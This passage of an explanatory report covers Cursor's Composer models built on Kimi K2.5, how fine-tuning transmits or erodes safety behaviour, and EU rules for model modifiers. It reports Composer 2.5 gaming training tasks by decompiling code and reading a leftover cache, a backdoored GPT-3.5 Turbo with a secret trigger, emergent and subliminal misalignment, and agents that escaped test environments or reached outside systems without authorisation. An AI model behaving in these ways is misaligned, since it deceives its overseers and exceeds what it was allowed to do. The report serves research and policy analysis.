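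The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two common versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench, and the median task description is only 390 characters long. The test is relevant to Cursor's customers, but it also favours a model trained on the same kind of work. K2.5 scored slightly lower on it than the original Composer, which scored 38.0.

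The earlier versions give a rough idea of where the improvement came from. Cursor says it increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5, and the CursorBench score rose from 38.0 to 44.2. Composer 2 then added continued pre-training and reached 61.3. Moonshot's model, the continued pre-training and the new reinforcement learning all contributed to that result, but the scores don't show how much each one added.

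### The launch without Kimi's name

Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that Cursor called the model "frontier-level" in its announcement and credited the gains to its first continued pre-training run, but did not say whose model it had continued to train.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn discovered the omission within hours, when he routed the editor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found a Kimi model identifier in a request. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot's staff examined it after Fynn's post, but VentureBeat's is more specific.

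On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor had Moonshot's approval to use K2.5, whatever the licence required it to display.

Sanger then called the omission "a miss", as The Decoder reports. He promised to name the base model next time. Cursor did so in its technical report on Composer 2 and again when it announced Composer 2.5.

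The Decoder guesses that Cursor didn't name Kimi as its base model because that would have meant conceding that it couldn't build a frontier model by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Cursor hasn't confirmed this. The article also argues that Cursor could have advertised its use of Kimi, since a small company getting competitive results from an open model raises questions about the value of proprietary base models. That seems right, and customers had a reasonable interest in knowing which base Cursor used, since it tells them whose data and early training choices lie behind the product.

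### Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built from the same K2.5 checkpoint, with more training and two notable changes in method.

The first concerns how to correct individual mistakes in a long attempt. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For selected mistakes, Cursor inserted a hint into the text just before the mistake, such as a list of the tools that exist. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint, a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student.

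Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model has a 0.40 chance of calling a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lowers this to 0.02. The advantage of that call is ln(0.02 / 0.40), or −3.0. If the hint raises the probability of calling a valid tool from 0.30 to 0.75, the advantage of that call is +0.92. Cursor applied this correction only at the turn with the mistake, and kept the ordinary reward for the whole attempt.

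Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests check the result.

Composer 2.5 found ways around some of these tasks. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of the function it was supposed to rewrite. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Both workarounds were impressive engineering, but not what Cursor wanted to reward. Cursor says it caught them with monitoring tools, though it may have missed others.

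Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from Composer 2's 61.7%, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7%. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, up from 52.2%.

### A quarter, then 15%

After the discovery, Cursor's Lee Robinson defended Composer 2 by saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek. The Decoder reports the same figure as a share of pre-training rather than of total compute.

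A later statement on Cursor's *Composer* page supports the version about compute. It says of Composer 2.5 that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the base. The page's chart shows Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 separately, so the 15% appears to include both the original K2 run and the training that turned K2 into K2.5.

The two runs together took an estimated 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If Cursor counted in the same way, its shares imply these totals:

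| Model | Share from the base | Operations in the base | Operations added by Cursor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

The change from 25% to 15% means that Cursor's added computation nearly doubled. "About a quarter" is imprecise. If the true share was between 20% and 30%, Cursor added between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to Composer 2.

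The shares also depend on what Cursor counted. Reinforcement learning must generate each attempt before training on it, which adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. Counting hours of chip time would give different shares again, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

### What a compute share measures

A compute share measures how much of the computation each company paid for. It helps in judging the accusation that Cursor's Composer 2 was just Kimi with a new name. A company that adds three times the base model's original computation has done something substantial, even if the exact multiple is uncertain.

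Compute share is a poor measure of how much each company contributed to the model's ability. OpenAI's post-training of InstructGPT took under 2% of the total compute, but labellers strongly preferred the result to GPT-3. By compute share, GPT-3's pre-training would get over 98% of the credit for InstructGPT, and Moonshot's training would get 15% of the credit for Composer 2.5. Yet both base models supplied the same things, namely the language, knowledge and basic programming skill that the later training worked with.

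Removing the base makes the problem plainer. If Cursor had started its reinforcement learning from random weights, the model would have written gibberish, failed every test and learned nothing. Cursor's 85% was worth something only because of the other 15%. (The dependence also runs the other way, since K2.5 alone scored 36.0 on CursorBench.)

The same amount of compute can also provide less information in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In pre-training, a passage of 200,000 tokens gives the model about 200,000 predictions to correct. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of the same length takes at least as much compute to process and may earn only one reward at the end. Reinforcement learning could therefore account for a large share of compute partly because learning from so few rewards requires more of it.

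The share can also change when the model's performance doesn't. If Cursor had doubled its training on Composer 2 without improving the model, Moonshot's share would have fallen from 25% to 14%, even though Moonshot's weights would have been just as important.

The figure leaves out several contributions. Moonshot designed the architecture, prepared the data and presumably paid for experiments that failed. Cursor had records of how programmers work that few other companies could match. Its *Composer* page also describes training the model with customers' interactions as a reward signal and releasing an improved version several times a day. Those customers supply something close to preference data and use almost no training compute in doing so.

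Comparing the finished model with its starting point on the same tests gives a better measure, provided the tests are fair to both. Applying Cursor's whole recipe to a different base of similar size would be better still. If the result were about as good, Kimi would be replaceable. Cursor's experiment on the small Qwen model used some of the same recipe, but it was designed to study loss and reward, not to compare bases.

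### From Composer to Grok

Cursor said that a shortage of compute was keeping it from training on a larger scale. In April 2026, it made a deal with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that SpaceX got the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. By the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

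The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* adds that this model would not be built on an open-source model, would be about as large as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would handle tasks beyond coding.

Grok 4.5 is probably the model they meant. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release on 8 July. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, and that this was its first model for more than software engineering. The rest of the description fits, and Cursor names no outside base model, though the announcement doesn't use the words "from scratch".

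Cursor's contribution also changed. Its data had previously been used in the later stages of training another organisation's model, whereas Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how people and agents work with code. Cursor found that the training data had accidentally included an old snapshot of its own codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of the main comparison.

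SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August in a share exchange that valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 two days earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). On 21 September, SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.7 in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), with a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. Cursor says Grok 4.7 was also jointly trained.

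On 30 November, the Cursor product became Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product kept the agent software that had made it popular. Customers can still choose models from other companies.

By December 2026, the company had shipped jointly trained models and still offered one built on Kimi. Cursor's page for Composer 2.5 notes the new name and still lists Moonshot's K2.5 as the base. It also says the larger model is still in training, but that text seems to date from the spring. Cursor has promised more models of Composer 2.5's size, which could start from Moonshot's weights again or from a smaller SpaceXAI model.

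## What a downstream developer inherits and what further training undoes

A company that builds on another organisation's model gets that model's refusals, political leanings and gaps in knowledge along with its skills. Further training weakens some of these and leaves others in place, often without the company noticing. Sometimes one developer can detect a problem but only the other can repair it.

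### Refusals that fade by accident

A customer can undo part of a model's safety training without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two finished assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and fine-tuned them for one pass on popular, harmless datasets. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

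| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Training on deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, even when there were very few of them.

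Newer models have the same weakness. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained on only 1,600 harmless examples using LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

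The type of data made a large difference. These are the LoRA results for seven of the models, each trained three times on each dataset:

| Fine-tuning data | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code Alpaca, coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
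| GSM8K maths and MedQA medical questions | 3 of 42 | – |

All three exceptions in the last row came from training OLMo 2 13B on maths. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. Training all the weights on the instruction datasets raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from 0.7% to between 54% and 84%.

Changing only the random seed between runs shifted compliance by up to 26 points. A developer therefore has to test the exact checkpoint it plans to release.

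Fine-tuning on a maths dataset isn't guaranteed to be safe either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after ordinary LoRA training of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues saw no visible damage from the same combination. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the different results.

### Why the model stops refusing

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be more helpful might conflict with keeping it harmless. Cao and colleagues tested one version of the first idea, in which the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

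They trained linear probes on each original model's internal state to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

At the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured as d′, was between 97% and 113% of its original value in every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model complied with had moved furthest.

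The fine-tuned models therefore still represent a request to rob a bank as harmful, but that representation leads to a refusal less often. One possible reason is that instruction datasets are full of open-ended requests followed immediately by help, which may teach the model to start helping at the position where it would have started to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues, from the geometry of the weights, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover.

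A probe shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their probes also did worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, where models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

The downstream developer causes this loss and can detect it by running the same safety test before and after training, but repairing it is harder. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, no better than with 500. The upstream developer has the full set of safety data and could repeat the original training, but it may never see the fine-tuned model.

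RefusalGuard instead limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's internal geometry. It preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA during maths training, but it can reduce the model's ability somewhat. In a harsher test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% on GSM8K with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected.

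Researchers asked a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others praised Nazi ideology. With the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

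Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way.
- Neither did a model that saw the same insecure code after users had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but it didn't show the same broad misalignment.

The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent motive changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the intent the examples imply as well as their content. A model that slips flaws into code without telling the user is behaving like a malicious assistant, and fine-tuning seems to generalise that character.

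A later study by Wang and colleagues, which they summarise, supports this by finding that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature inside the model, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tests. Turner and colleagues found the effect at rates of up to 40% with three such datasets, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

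The upstream developer's safety training does not seem to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They advise caution about the size of this difference because the base model answers everything in code, and some of its replies could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

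A standard refusal test could miss the misalignment, since models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests. The format of the questions also matters, as asking for answers in Python code raised the rate of misalignment, even in models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution, because misalignment develops alongside skill at the task. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A short round of training on good examples then reduced it considerably, even when those examples came from another field. A downstream developer that detects this kind of damage can therefore repair it.

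The evidence has limits because GPT-4o judged the answers, there were only eight main questions, and most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

### Knowledge the base model never learned

Safeguards that an upstream developer builds into pre-training can last much longer than refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

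The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general ability.

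The researchers then trained the models for 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Cao and colleagues similarly weakened refusals with just 200 steps of training on everyday instructions. Refusals and circuit breaking suppress the use of knowledge that a model still has, while the filtered models had little knowledge to recover.

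Filtering doesn't help if somebody supplies the missing information. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt at the same time.

A newer study gives a much less reassuring figure for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens. They then measured how much training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for the largest size:

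| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then suppression after pre-training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

To suppress knowledge during pre-training, the researchers interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This multiplied the amount of further training needed for recovery by about 20, compared with 3 for the smallest model, and had little effect on performance on general text.

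The filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. But the tests are quite different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, which wouldn't help it answer a specialist question. Medicine is also a broad subject that overlaps with much of the text left after filtering. How well filtering lasts probably depends on how narrow the topic is and on what counts as recovery.

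Developers of biological models already rely on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that further training on the missing genomes can restore some of the lost capability.

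Pre-training can also instil lasting behaviour, as it did with Tice and colleagues' alignment documents. Only the upstream developer can leave knowledge out of pre-training, so a downstream developer who wants a model without certain knowledge has to choose a base model that never had it.

### Political censorship in models built on Chinese weights

Chinese models often avoid topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, describes a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western models.

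Chinese companies censor both through training and through filters in their online services. Developers who download the weights get whatever the model learned in training, but not the filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. Models with the same name can therefore behave differently depending on who hosts them.

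Some of the censorship is in the weights, though. *R1dacted* (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that reliably trigger it in R1, and examined the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the finding that the censorship carries over to distilled models. If the versions built on Meta's Llama also censor, they must have learned it from R1's answers.

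Models derived from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models don't always keep the original restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

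The variation in results is unsurprising, because the censorship seems to lie mainly in how a model responds rather than in what it knows. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that models which all detected the same political content gave very different answers. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. This resembles the gap between recognising harm and refusing it, and suggests that later training can change the response without reteaching the facts.

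The stage at which a model acquires the censorship matters to anyone choosing between a base model and a finished assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5's base and post-trained versions and found that China-sensitive topics stood out more than any other group. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed nothing similar. This is consistent with Qwen acquiring the censorship in post-training, though the researchers do not say that Alibaba installed it deliberately. They also found that these topics stood out in an early DeepSeek base model, so starting from a base model may not avoid the problem entirely.

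Post-training by an outside developer can remove the censorship but doesn't do so reliably. To measure how much the base model contributes to it, researchers would have to give Chinese and Western base models identical post-training and compare the results.

Avoiding Chinese weights doesn't rule out this influence either. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training data of several Claude and GPT models, and that these models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it. After the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 state-scripted news examples, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

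### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A downstream developer can also inherit traits from a model whose weights it never used. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their main experiment:

1. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls.
2. They had it write sequences of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else.
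3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these sequences.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that a judging model rated harmless. The student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. In both cases, the rate for students of aligned teachers stayed below 1%.

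Students reliably picked up a teacher's preferences only when both started from the same base model. Among pairs of different models, this happened only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any model should have been able to learn it.

Cloud and colleagues prove that this can happen in any neural network. A simplified version of the argument considers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. J is a matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some prompts change when its weights change, so the teacher's outputs on those prompts shift by about JΔ_T. The student now takes one step towards matching them, with squared error as its loss and a learning rate η (including constant factors). Its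 weights move by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

The inner product of the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

This is never negative, and it is positive if the teacher's outputs changed at all, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts were about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, J and Δ_T no longer describe the same network, and the argument fails.

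This matters because so many developers build on the same few base models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen models were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, report more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. If one company's Qwen derivative has a hidden flaw and another company trains its own Qwen derivative on the flawed model's outputs, the flaw could spread through data that looks clean.

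Distilling specialists into one model, as Xiaomi does, may carry a similar risk, because the student and its teachers start from the same checkpoint. A coding specialist that had learned to cheat might pass that tendency to the student, even through honest solutions. This is a guess, since Cloud and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text. They also used simple prompts, and some preferences didn't transfer in some models, for unknown reasons.

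Choosing a teacher with a different base should block this route, but not others. Training on pairs of responses written by Qwen models, which have a different base, made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

### What testing can reveal, and what only the upstream developer knows

Without the upstream data, a downstream developer can still compare its model with the one it started from, and should do so in the languages its customers use. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful prompts in English, but 13.7% of its answers were unsafe when they translated the prompts into other languages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the unsafe share fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. English results are therefore a poor guide to safety in other languages, since the unsafe share there can be higher or lower.

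Tests also need controls, because censorship can look like safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models help spread false claims, found that Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The researchers then tried 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

A developer with the weights can also examine the model's internal features. Cao and colleagues' probe ranks fine-tuned versions of a model by how much their refusals have weakened, without generating answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of two models to find where they differ. It found a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, without access to their training data.

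Safety tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when the prompt contained a secret phrase. On their ordinary safety test, it gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added the phrase, the rate was 63.3%. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to guess it.

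A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is also ambiguous, because the model may never have learned the material or may only be suppressing it. A downstream developer could find out by trying to restore the knowledge, but if it succeeded, it would have created the model it wanted to avoid. The upstream developer can check what it filtered from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies have mentioned such filtering, but that none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

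The upstream developer also knows which models wrote its synthetic data and which earlier checkpoints it used, at least for its own part of the chain. Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should cover these origins as well as behaviour. NVIDIA's list of the models behind Nemotron's training examples is a useful start because others can use it to check whether a teacher and a student share a base model. A downstream developer can't reconstruct such a list from the weights.

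## Who is responsible under law and licence

A company that builds on another developer's weights depends on what that developer chooses or is required to disclose. The European Union and California both have laws about who must document and test an AI model, but they treat a model with two developers differently. The weights' licence adds further duties, mostly about giving credit.

### Provider, downstream modifier and developer

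The EU's AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, would qualify, but a model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, would not.

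Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

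A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a general-purpose model, other than the original provider or somebody acting on its behalf. Companies that only help with the work usually don't count. A company that commissions a model from another company and markets it is the provider, while a website that hosts the weights is not. Who counts as the modifier is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights, which OpenAI had in that example, may be an important factor.

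California's SB 53 applies to a frontier developer, meaning a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model above a compute threshold. It has no separate category for those who modify an existing model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how much somebody must change a model to become its provider. The Commission's answer is that the change must be significant, in the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses compute:

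compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a change would affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because larger models take more compute to train on the same amount of data. If the threshold were a fixed number, modifiers of larger models would reach it with less data.

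A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of a general threshold, either the Act's 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk or the Commission's own 10²³ for general-purpose models:

| Original model | Substitute threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² operations |

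These substitutes can be much stricter than the rule they replace. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the usual threshold would be a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. A modifier who couldn't find out the original figure would reach the substitute threshold at 3.3 × 10²², about one-sixtieth as much compute. An upstream developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject downstream companies to a stricter threshold, though the rule doesn't penalise the developer for this.

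A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. In an FAQ, the European Commission says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explained that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't carry the full set of obligations for a small change.

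The limit may not apply to systemic-risk duties. If the original model already had systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the one-third line takes on those duties too, and the guidelines don't confine them to the modification. That makes sense, because nobody can test only the modified part of a model for dangerous behaviour.

The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. Law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that the threshold applies only to downstream actors. If Moonshot had given Kimi K2.5 all of Cursor's extra training, the Commission would have regarded the result as the same model at a later stage of development.

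### Was the rule changed in 2026?

The one-third rule has probably not changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's note, dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But the guidelines themselves are dated 18 July 2025, and the content that the note describes, including the 10²³ threshold, matches the 2025 text. The simplest explanation is that the note misdates the guidelines. It also doesn't discuss modifiers, so it gives no reason to think that the rule has changed.

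A regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. According to Mayer Brown, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, narrowed some definitions and banned apps that undress people in images. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

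Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, who represents companies that deal with the Office, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests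 for information* that the Office's approach before August had been very cooperative.

The best-known cases happened over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing because it exempts research.

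By October, the Commission was facing criticism for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Requests for information are an early step, and these two cases don't test the one-third rule because they concern companies that train their own models. Mätzler also mentions that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, who have a right under the Act to complain about an upstream provider. That channel could matter for modified models.

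### California's single total

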